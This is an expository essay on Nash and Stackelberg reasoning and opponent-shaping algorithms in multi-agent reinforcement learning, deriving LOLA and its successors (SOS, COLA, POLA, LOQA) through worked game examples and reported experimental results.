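# Nash and Stackelberg Reasoning and Opponent Shaping in Learning Agents

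## What a learner holds fixed: Nash play, Stackelberg leadership and partial agency

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what one party gets depends on what the others choose. Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, each improve by trial and error in such situations. To improve, an agent has to assume something about the others. Most learning agents assume that the others will keep behaving as they do now, and look for the best reply. In a smaller family of methods, the agent predicts how the others will respond or learn, and chooses its behaviour accordingly. Researchers call this opponent shaping when the agent aims to influence the others' learning, although the "opponent" may be a partner or a person.

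In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) expected artificial learners to interact with people and with one another in settings that mix cooperation and competition. In such settings, an agent that can lead another learner might draw it into an arrangement that benefits both, or might take advantage of it. Whether taking advantage of it amounts to manipulation is partly a moral question, but it also depends on the technical question of what each agent holds fixed when it decides what to do.

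Game theory supplies the vocabulary. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, including how it reacts to others. It may involve chance; an agent that plays one action 30 percent of the time and another 70 percent has a mixed policy. A best response is the policy that earns an agent most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of policies, each a best response to the others taken as fixed. In symbols, policies $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$ form a Nash equilibrium if

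$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{for every alternative } \pi_1,$$

and likewise for player 2, where $u_1$ is player 1's payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts this in a learner's terms: freeze everyone except one agent, let that agent improve its policy, and find that it has nothing to improve; then do the same for each of the others.

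The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg gave his name to a lopsided version. One player, the leader, commits to a policy first. The follower sees the commitment and best-responds to it. A leader who knows this solves

$$\max_{\pi_1} \; u_1\big(\pi_1, \mathrm{BR}_2(\pi_1)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi_1)$ is the follower's best response. The maximum is the leader's Stackelberg value. The follower's policy no longer appears as a constant in the leader's problem; it has become a function of what the leader does.

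### One game in full

In this example game, the leader picks the row and the follower picks the column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top gives the leader one more point than bottom in either column, so if the players move at the same time, a leader who takes the follower's column as given plays top. The follower expects this and plays left to get 1 point instead of 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the leader 2 points and the follower 1.

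Now let the leader commit first, in full view. Committing to bottom already helps, because the follower then prefers right and the leader collects 3. A mixture does better still. Suppose the leader plays top with probability $p$. The follower earns $p$ by going left and $1-p$ by going right, so it goes right as long as $p$ is below one half, and the leader earns

$$4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p.$$

This rises with $p$ until the follower switches. Above one half the follower goes left, and the leader's payoff drops to $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, which is at most 2. At exactly one half the follower earns 0.5 either way. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and 1.5 otherwise.

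The leader hardly needs the favourable tie-break. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses the same game with the leader's payoffs one point lower. In its example, the leader plays top 49 percent of the time and bottom 51 percent, so the follower strictly prefers right. With the payoffs in the table, this strategy gives the leader 3.49.

The follower earns 0.5 under the even mixture, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium or if the leader committed to bottom. The leader's last half-point gain therefore comes with an equal loss for the follower. In some other games, commitment leaves both players better off.

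The leader gains from commitment only if the commitment is binding and the follower sees it. Conitzer points out that merely announcing "bottom" does not help the leader. Once the follower has gone right, the leader would earn an extra point by switching back to top. The follower can work this out, so it plays left anyway. When the leader commits to a mixture, the follower must know the odds but not the outcome. If the leader tossed a coin in public and committed to the result, the follower would respond to top or bottom instead of the mixture, and the leader could not get more than 3.

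Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to mixtures does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the same game played simultaneously. Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device sends each player a private recommendation. Without mixing, commitment can hurt the leader. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. A player who commits to heads loses every time, while one who commits to an even mixture breaks even, as in the Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In two-player zero-sum games, as Conitzer notes, the best commitments and the Nash policies coincide. Commitment therefore helps only where the players' interests partly overlap, as they do in most dealings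 between people and most of the situations that worry AI safety researchers.

A leader that knows the follower's payoffs accurately can also compute its best commitment easily. For each follower action, it finds the most it can earn from a mixture to which that action is a best response, then chooses the mixture with the highest payoff. In the game above, "left" requires $p \ge 1/2$ and yields at most 2, and "right" requires $p \le 1/2$ and yields at most 3.5, so the best commitment yields 3.5. Conitzer explains that this procedure runs fast even on large games in table form, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

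### The leader's gradient

Learning agents usually adjust parameters, often the weights of a neural network, rather than work through a table of payoffs. They move the parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises their payoff. A Stackelberg leader's gradient has an extra term.

In the two-by-two game the follower's response comes as a sudden jump at one half, which makes it awkward for this purpose. A smoother case is the one Conitzer gives as the standard example of leadership, two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the market price is 12 minus total output. If the leader makes $x$ units and the follower $y$, the leader's profit is $u_1 = x(12 - x - y)$ and the follower's is $u_2 = y(12 - x - y)$. The follower's best response to $x$ is $r(x) = (12 - x)/2$. The leader's profit changes with $x$ as follows:

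$$\frac{d}{dx}\,u_1\big(x, r(x)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial u_1}{\partial y}\cdot r'(x)}_{\text{effect through the follower}}$$

The direct effect is $12 - 2x - y$. The effect through the follower is $x/2$, the product of $\partial u_1/\partial y$ and $r'(x)$. The first factor is $-x$ because each extra unit the follower produces lowers the price on everything the leader sells. The second is $-1/2$ because the follower cuts back by half a unit for every unit the leader adds.

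If both firms consider only the direct effect, they settle at 4 units each and earn 16 each. Neither can gain by changing its output while the other's stays the same, so this is the Nash equilibrium. But the effect through the follower is still $+2$ there, so a leader that takes it into account expands to 6 units. The follower cuts its output to 3, and the leader earns 18 to the follower's 9. The direct effect is now $-3$, which cancels the effect through the follower, $+3$. The leader produces more than it would if the rival's output were fixed, because this makes the rival produce less.

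When the follower is a learner with many parameters, nobody has a tidy formula for $r$. Garrido-Merchán gives the general recipe. If the follower's parameters $\phi$ have settled where its own payoff is flat, implicit differentiation gives their rate of change with the leader's parameters $\psi$ as

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi} = -\left(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}u_2\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\psi}u_2.$$

For the two firms, the second derivatives are $-2$ and $-1$, which give the $-1/2$ found above. A leader that computes its gradient this way must know or estimate the follower's payoff function.

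A naive learner keeps the direct effect and drops the other. Foerster and colleagues define it by the update

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

where $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two agents' parameters, $V^1$ is the first agent's expected total payoff and $\delta$ is the size of the step. The other agent's parameters enter the formula as a constant. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes the same assumption as taking the other agents to be part of the environment and static between episodes. Once the step is over, the other agent has usually taken a step too, and the naive learner starts again from the new constant. Garrido-Merchán's verdict on this habit seems right: treating others as part of the environment is correct for opponents who have stopped changing and false for a training run in which everyone is learning at once.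 It remains the norm all the same. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that training typically takes no account of how an agent's actions will influence the future learning of others.

Learning agents also need a substitute for the leader's binding commitment, and a difference in learning speed can provide one. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019), the leader follows the two-term gradient while the follower climbs its own ordinary gradient, and the leader must learn more slowly. The follower then has time to come close to its best response before the leader has moved much, so to the follower the leader's policy is almost a commitment. If the leader adjusted as fast as the follower, it would lose this near-commitment and the agents would be back in something like the simultaneous game.

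### Partial agents and stop-gradients

In *Partial Agency*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019) observes that an agent's payoff depends on its policy in two ways. The policy produces actions that have effects, and other players who know the policy, or come to know it, adjust their behavior. On Demski's reading, an agent in a Nash equilibrium maximizes its payoff through its actions and ignores how other players' knowledge of its policy affects that payoff.

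In the two-by-two game, let $f(p, q)$ be the leader's payoff when it plays top with probability $p$ and the follower responds as if that probability were $q$. As computed earlier, $f(p, q)$ is $3 + p$ when $q$ is below one half and $1 + p$ when $q$ is above it. A Nash player takes $q$ as given and picks the best $p$, which is always 1. For the follower's expectation to be correct, $q$ must also be 1, so the payoff is 2. Finding a Nash equilibrium therefore requires solving for a fixed point, where $q$ equals the $p$ chosen in response to it. The Stackelberg leader doesn't need this step because it knows that $q$ moves with $p$. It maximizes $f(p, p)$ and gets 3.5.

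Software for training neural networks includes an instruction, the stop-gradient, that marks a quantity as a constant during learning. The quantity still affects the result, but the learner's updates ignore any influence the learner had on it. Demski describes Nash play as learning that sends the gradient through the first argument of $f$ and blocks it at the second. The naive firm in the duopoly likewise treats its rival's output as a constant, so although it continually influences that output, nothing in its training pushes it to use the influence.

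A partial agent, in Demski's sense, optimizes through some channels of its influence and ignores others. Demski finds the idea mathematically odd, and the game of chicken shows why. Each driver prefers to go straight while the other swerves. With the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two drivers who both swerve get 6 each, a driver who goes straight against one who swerves gets 7 while the other gets 2, and a crash gives both 0. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomize, each goes straight one time in three and earns about 4.67. If one driver goes straight slightly more often than that, and the other knows it, the other's best response is to swerve every time, and the first driver's payoff rises to more than 6.3. Demski asks why anyone would train an agent to pass up that gain if other players really will learn its policy and react.

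Part of Demski's answer is that people often want partial agents. For example, when a belief and the world disagree, one should change the belief. A forecaster that altered the world to fit its forecasts would be improving its accuracy in a way nobody intended. Demski also counts machines that respect an off button, or that refrain from manipulating the people around them, as partial agents, and suggests that training tends to produce partial agents by default. Demski describes the concept as a set of rough intuitions, calls the division into partial and full agents crude, and doubts whether an agent that merely cares little about the future should count as partial.

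### Actions, policies and ways of learning

An agent that "holds the others fixed" can hold fixed their actions, their policies, or how they revise those policies. Conflating these causes much confusion. The iterated prisoner's dilemma shows how they differ.

In each round of this game, two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Axelrod (2000) defines it by four payoffs, with $T > R > P > S$: the temptation $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, the reward $R$ for mutual cooperation, the punishment $P$ for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff $S$ for cooperating against a defector. Usually $R > (S+T)/2$ is also required, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. According to *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, Axelrod's computer tournament used $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$ in games of 200 moves. Anatol Rapoport's entry,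 tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

An agent that holds the other player's actions fixed will defect in every round against any opponent. Defecting gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

Suppose the learner instead holds the other's policy fixed, and that policy is tit-for-tat. The learner's move this round then decides the other's move in the next. Garrido-Merchán treats this as a small planning problem with two situations, "the other is about to cooperate" and "the other is about to defect". Three ways of playing are worth comparing, and their ranking depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Always cooperating earns a total payoff of $3/(1-\gamma)$, always defecting earns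 $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and alternating between defecting and cooperating earns $5/(1-\gamma^2)$.

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | **5.25** | 5.21 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | **7.81** |
| 0.8 | **15.00** | 9.00 | 13.89 |

Against tit-for-tat, a very impatient agent, with a discount factor below 1/4, defects throughout. Between 1/4 and 2/3 it alternates between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and then 0. Above 2/3 it cooperates in every round. Tit-for-tat is then a best response to itself, so two players using it are in a Nash equilibrium and earn 3 a round. The condition $R > (S+T)/2$ matters here because it makes a patient agent prefer cooperating, which earns 3 a round, to alternating, which averages 2.5.

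So a Nash player may provoke reactions in the other player and profit from them. It cooperates today because this brings cooperation tomorrow, and it refrains from defecting because it expects retaliation. But it takes the rule that generates these reactions as given. The fact that one agent steers another's moves is therefore not enough to show that it is a Stackelberg leader or that it is manipulative.

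Treating the other player's policy as fixed can fail when that player learns. If a patient agent faces a player who currently cooperates no matter what, and assumes this won't change, its best response is to defect forever and collect 5 a round. But the other player then earns 0, and a competent learner will start to defect, after which both get 1. An agent that also accounts for the other player's learning has a reason to play something like tit-for-tat from the start, so that the other player keeps learning to cooperate. It would then get 3 a round for as long as the game lasts.

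Naive learners don't reason this far. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of them on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, starting from random policies. The agents learned to defect with high probability, although their policies could react to the previous round, which is enough to play tit-for-tat. This is probably because a random policy barely responds to the other agent's actions, so the best reply to it is defection. As both agents move toward defection, reciprocity never develops.

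A learner can anticipate changes in its opponent's policy without trying to shape them. Foerster and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and Lesser in which an agent predicts its opponent's next learning step and best-responds to the resulting policy, but treats that policy as given. In Foerster and colleagues' own method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), the agent also accounts for its own effect on the opponent's next step, so it can shape what the opponent learns.

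A shaper lets the other agent's policy change but still holds fixed the rule by which it changes. LOLA, for example, assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses this assumption in its training procedure. Against a naive learner, its learning-aware agent differentiates its payoff through the naive learner's updates, and so accounts for its influence on the other's learning. Against another learning-aware agent, it uses the ordinary partial gradient, as a naive learner would, and treats the other's policy as a constant.

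Conitzer's analysis of commitment suggests that whether an agent counts as partial generally depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the game, as well as on the agent. He shows that a Stackelberg game is equivalent to a larger game in which choosing a commitment is itself a move and the follower's policy is a complete plan for answering every possible commitment. The leader is a Nash player in that larger game, because it best-responds to a plan that it takes as given. The same step can be repeated for learning, with whole policies as the moves and learning rules as the policies. The division between Demski's two channels shifts too, since an influence that counts as ignored in the smaller game may be an ordinary consequence of action in the larger one.

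## Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues believed LOLA was the first multi-agent reinforcement learning method that aims to shape what other agents learn. Many later methods modify its update rule to fix one of its faults, so the rule is worth deriving in full.

### Deriving the rule

Two agents have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ and expected total payoffs $V^1$ and $V^2$. Agent 1 uses LOLA. It supposes that agent 2 is a naive learner about to take one gradient step of size $\eta$:

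$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Agent 1 maximizes its payoff against agent 2 as it will be after that step, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which is a straight-line approximation, gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

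The added term is the dot product of agent 2's next parameter update and the direction of update that would most increase agent 1's return. It is positive when agent 2's update would raise agent 1's return and negative when it would lower it.

Agent 1 then needs to know how this sum changes with its own parameters. Both $\Delta\theta^2$ and $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule produces two terms on top of the naive gradient:

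$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{anticipation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{shaping}}$$

The names "anticipation" and "shaping" come from Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. In anticipation, agent 1 treats agent 2's predicted step as fixed and adjusts its own update in response. In shaping, agent 1 treats that step as something it can influence. The shaping term contains the matrix $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, which describes how agent 2's gradient changes with agent 1's parameters, and the vector $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, which shows which changes in agent 2's parameters would increase agent 1's value.

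Foerster and colleagues kept the shaping term and dropped anticipation, because they wanted to study influence over the opponent's learning. Their rule, with $\delta$ as agent 1's own step size, is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1.$$

To compute its LOLA update exactly, agent 1 must know both payoff functions and agent 2's current parameters. Agent 2 needs only its own payoff gradient, from which it cannot tell that agent 1 is shaping its learning.

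The shaping term is a one-step version of the term in the Stackelberg leader's gradient that accounts for the follower's response. A leader works out where the follower will end up, while a LOLA agent works out where the follower will be after one learning step. For the two firms of the previous section, the leader's term is $x/2$ when it makes $x$ units, and LOLA's is $\eta x$, where $\eta$ is the step size it assumes for its rival, called the look-ahead rate. Against a naive rival, a LOLA firm therefore settles at an output of $6/(1.5-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ it makes about 4.3 units and earns 16.5, slightly more than the Nash output of 4 and profit of 16. With $\eta = 0.5$ one step takes the rival exactly to its best response, so the LOLA firm reaches the leader's output of 6 and profit of 18. With $\eta = 1$ it expects the rival to yield far more than it will, produces 12 units, drives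 the price to zero and earns nothing. The look-ahead rate can therefore be too small or too large for a given opponent.

### Anticipation against shaping, in numbers

Garrido-Merchán works through a smaller game in which player 1 controls a number $x$ and earns $u_1 = xy$, while player 2 controls $y$ and earns $u_2 = -xy$. The only equilibrium is at the origin.

Player 1's naive gradient is $y$. Player 2's gradient is $-x$, so a naive step of size $h$ changes $y$ by $-hx$. Looking one such step ahead, player 1 maximizes $x(y - hx)$, whose derivative is $y - 2hx$. Half of the correction, $-2hx$, is anticipation, although Garrido-Merchán calls all of it the shaping term. If player 1 treats the forecast $y - hx$ as fixed, its gradient is $y - hx$. The remaining $-hx$ appears only when player 1 also accounts for the effect of its own $x$ on the size of player 2's step.

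Suppose both players start at 0.5, a distance of 0.707 from the origin, and take steps of 0.1 with $h = 0.1$ for fifty rounds. Player 2 stays naive.

| Player 1's gradient | Distance after 50 rounds | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: $y$ | 0.907 | spirals outward |
| Naive and shaping: $y - hx$ | 0.675 | circles without end |
| Naive, anticipation and shaping: $y - 2hx$ | 0.502 | spirals inward |

Naive play multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1.01}$ every round. The rule Foerster and colleagues published adds only the shaping term to the naive update. If one player uses it against a naive learner, $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays constant, so the pair moves around a slightly flattened loop between 0.673 and 0.707 from the origin. If both players use it, play converges, and the distance shrinks each round, reaching 0.551 after fifty.

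The anticipation and shaping terms are equal here because the game is zero-sum. If $V^2 = -V^1$, swapping the two payoff functions in the shaping term flips two signs, which cancel and leave the anticipation term. The two terms are therefore equal in every zero-sum game at this level of approximation, but they differ when the players' interests partly overlap.

A version of the ultimatum game used by Hutter shows how shaping an opponent's learning differs from anticipating it. A proposer has \$10 and offers either a fair split of \$5 each or an unfair split that keeps \$8 and gives the responder \$2. The responder always accepts the fair split but can reject the unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. A naive responder learns to accept because \$2 is better than nothing, and a responder that anticipates the proposer's next step learns to accept for the same reason. Only shaping gives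 the responder a reason to refuse. If it accepts unfair offers with probability $p$, they earn the proposer $8p$ dollars on average, so the proposer learns to be fair once $p$ falls below 5/8. Hutter found that with a large enough look-ahead rate, a LOLA responder becomes less willing to accept unfair offers in some regions of the game. Where this works, the responder's payoff rises from \$2 to \$5 and the proposer's falls from \$8 to \$5.

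### The first experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested their rule on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96 and payoffs of 0 for defecting against a cooperator, −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector. Each agent remembered only the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for after each of the four possible outcomes. With policies this small, the researchers could calculate payoffs and gradients exactly.

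Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, which is almost pure defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and, by the researchers' measure, played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 percent. Naive pairs scored about 21 percent on that measure, but their payoffs show that hardly any were cooperating. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games instead of using exact ones, as learners in richer environments must, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17, with more variation between runs, while naive pairs stayed at −1.98.

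In repeated matching pennies, the naive learners never settled. They drifted into nearly predictable play that their opponents could exploit, and their payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.37. LOLA pairs found the even mixture in 98.8 percent of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The researchers think a LOLA agent recognizes that exploiting a small lapse would expose it to the opponent's next step. The small game above suggests a more mechanical explanation, in which two shaping terms damp the rotation that naive learning produces.

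"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also reports a round-robin tournament between LOLA and four older learning algorithms, with 1,000 episodes of 200 moves for each pairing. LOLA had the highest average score on the prisoner's dilemma. It finished around the middle on matching pennies, which is unsurprising because its advantage lies in games where both players can gain.

The hardest test was the Coin Game, a grid world devised by Lerer and Peysakhovich in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points, so two agents that take every coin they can average zero. Cooperating takes a sequence of moves, and the policies were recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier moves. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about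 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. Those LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters. When each agent had to infer the other's policy from its moves, the share fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected of agents that ignore colour.

A method for influencing naive learners could lead to an arms race, in which each side models the other one level deeper. To check for this, Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent. Each cell gives the row agent's average payoff per round, followed by the column agent's.

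| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

The table shows that an agent does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether the other agent is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. Against a LOLA agent, going one level further to second-order LOLA lowers the agent's result from −1.04 to −1.17. In this game, a naive learner also benefits from being shaped by a LOLA agent. It gets less than the LOLA agent (−1.54 against −1.28), but much more than it would get against another naive learner.

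This result is weak evidence that LOLA cannot be exploited, because it covers only one game and one family of gradient-based opponents. The researchers wrote that a wider search should find ways to exploit LOLA learners, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules.

### Arrogance

Naive learning stops when each agent's own gradient is zero. LOLA can keep updating there, because its shaping term can be nonzero at an equilibrium. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) built a game to show the harm this can do in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*.

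Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces $x$ and $y$. The bicycle moves smoothly when the forces cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their payoffs are

$$u_1 = 2x - (x+y)^2, \qquad u_2 = 2y - (x+y)^2.$$

Write $s$ for $x+y$. Each rider's naive gradient is $2(1-s)$, so naive learners come to rest wherever $s = 1$, and their payoffs there add up to zero. Now let both riders use LOLA with anticipation included and a look-ahead rate of $\alpha$. Each reasons that extra effort will make the other back off, and each gains a shaping term of $4\alpha s$. At $s=1$ that term still pushes both of them forward. They stop only at

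$$s = \frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha},$$

which for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 4/3. There the riders lose 4/9 each on average, and Letcher and colleagues measured exactly that over 300 runs. They called the behaviour "arrogant": each agent assumes that it is the one doing the shaping.

The same assumption is correct against a naive rider. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total effort $s$ settles at 1.125. The LOLA rider then pushes 0.025 harder every round while the naive rider gives way by the same amount, and nothing in the payoffs stops this. Arrogance results when two agents that can each push a naive learner around face each other.

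Letcher and colleagues begin their repair with LookAhead, their name for an older method by Zhang and Lesser, which keeps anticipation but discards shaping. In code, this takes a single stop-gradient on $\Delta\theta^2$. LookAhead preserves equilibria, and they proved that it converges to stable fixed points (the counterpart, in games, of a local optimum) when it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so reciprocity evidently needs the shaping term.

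Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) therefore keeps shaping but reduces it when it becomes risky. The agent moves along $g + p\,c$, where $g$ is LookAhead's update direction, $c$ is the shaping term, and $p$ is between 0 and 1. Two conditions set $p$ at every step. The first limits $p$ whenever shaping pulls against $g$, so that the combined update still points broadly in LookAhead's direction. The second shrinks $p$ towards zero as the players' naive gradients approach zero, so that shaping fades out near an equilibrium. SOS has the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead. Its average loss in the tandem game was 0, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma it learned tit-for-tat about as reliably as LOLA.

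SOS solves the problem when both agents use it. But when Hutter ran LOLA against SOS in the tandem game, 100 times with all rates at 0.1, the LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner. Under the first condition, an SOS rider may never move against LookAhead's direction, which is backwards once $s$ exceeds 1, so the rider retreats as a naive rider would. Hutter then considers two people choosing which algorithm to deploy. Both do better if both pick SOS than if both pick LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other picks. The choice of learning rule is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and without some agreement Hutter expects people in competition to choose LOLA. In Foerster and colleagues' table, by contrast, the selfish choice of rule was also the best one for both sides.

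### Two agents that mistake each other for naive

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. Researchers had suspected that this mistake caused arrogance, and Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tried to correct the mistake in *COLA*.

One remedy is to model the opponent as a LOLA agent, then as an agent that models LOLA agents, and so on until the resulting step stops changing, which may never happen. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 and both riders starting at zero, the steps at successive levels are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and they keep growing. At a rate of 0.1, they converge quickly. Each level also needs a higher-order derivative than the one before.

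Willi and colleagues went straight for what an endless chain of reasoning would have to satisfy. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the updates that the two agents make at any given pair of policies. The updates are consistent if each is the best gradient step given the other:

$$f_1 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2), \qquad f_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2).$$

Consistent LOLA (COLA) trains two neural networks to produce updates that satisfy both equations as closely as possible across a region of policies. It needs no derivatives above second order, and it found nearly consistent updates in several small games, even at rates where the chain of reasoning diverges.

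Competitive gradient descent is an earlier algorithm with a closed-form update, and its inventors claimed that expanding the update as a series recovers increasingly high orders of LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that the series instead recovers higher orders of LookAhead, which does not shape the opponent's learning. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, competitive gradient descent leads to mutual defection.

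COLA's consistency helped in some games. At high look-ahead rates, it was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned something like a noisy tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff. In chicken, COLA swerved, while SOS and the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed. At low look-ahead rates, every method settled on the unfair split in the ultimatum game and on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the good results depend on assuming that the opponent takes large learning steps.

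Consistency did not eliminate arrogant behavior. Willi and colleagues proved that even consistent agents can leave the tandem game's equilibria for worse outcomes, which they call a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping. In my reading, this result is more important than the algorithm because it shows that a correct model of the other agent is not enough to prevent arrogant behavior.

Two riders can each predict the other's next step exactly and still both push forward, because each still gains from making the other yield.

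### One policy, many sets of weights

LOLA's updates also depend on how policies are parameterized, though this should not matter. In the game with $u_1 = xy$, suppose player 2's parameter is $z$, with $y = 2z$. The available policies and payoffs are the same, but a gradient step of size $h$ on $z$ changes $y$ by $-4hx$ instead of $-hx$, so both of player 1's correction terms become four times as large.

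In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed that the way a policy is parameterised can change what LOLA agents learn as well as how fast. They took the five-probability policies for the prisoner's dilemma and transformed the parameters with an invertible matrix, so every policy was still available. LOLA then stopped finding tit-for-tat. They also applied one LOLA update to each of two neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour, and got clearly different policies. This is a serious defect for an agent that has to infer its opponent's policy from moves, because many sets of weights fit the same moves and LOLA gives a different update for each.

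Proximal LOLA (POLA) modifies LOLA to measure the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for the policy that earns the most after agent 2 responds, minus a penalty for moving away from its current policy. It assumes that agent 2 solves the same kind of problem. These calculations depend only on the policies, so two agents that behave alike before an update also behave alike after it. Solving the problem exactly is usually infeasible, so practical versions approximate the solution with many small gradient steps.

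In 20 runs per setting, LOLA with a table of probabilities always found tit-for-tat, while LOLA with neural networks failed when the rewards for cooperating were low. POLA succeeded with both. The difference remained when agents could remember the entire game: LOLA pairs often learned to always defect, while POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other and still defected against a program that only defects. In the Coin Game, POLA came close to the highest cooperative score and scored only slightly lower when agents had to infer each other's policies. Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA did poorly in that game, but they caution against comparing this result directly with Foerster and colleagues' results.

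POLA agents still have an incorrect model of how another POLA agent will update. Each update also requires many simulated games.

### Shaping without simulating the learning step

All the methods so far simulate the opponent's learning step and differentiate through it. This means computing the simulated steps one after another and keeping each in memory, and a complicated opponent may require many steps.

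Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this by assuming something different about the opponent. An action's Q-value is the total payoff an agent can expect if it takes that action now and then plays on as usual. LOQA supposes that the opponent picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their Q-values:

$$\pi^2(b \mid s) \approx \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}.$$

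The agent's behaviour helps determine how much each action is worth to the opponent. If the agent defects more often after the opponent defects, defection becomes worth less to the opponent, and the agent's model of the opponent predicts less defection. The agent can estimate this influence from ordinary records of play, without computing second derivatives.

On the standard three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents trained for 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for POLA. The LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators, and −0.05 against a constant defector. The researchers then enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because an agent must travel further to take a coin. Every LOQA run met their strictest standard on grids up to six by six, and one run missed it at seven by seven. No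 POLA run met it on any grid larger than three by three. Each data point comes from only three runs, but the difference is large.

LOQA can shape only opponents that behave as its opponent model assumes, and it requires a fixed set of actions. It also trains largely by self-play, against current and past copies of itself, so good scores between LOQA agents are weaker evidence of how well it would do against unfamiliar agents.

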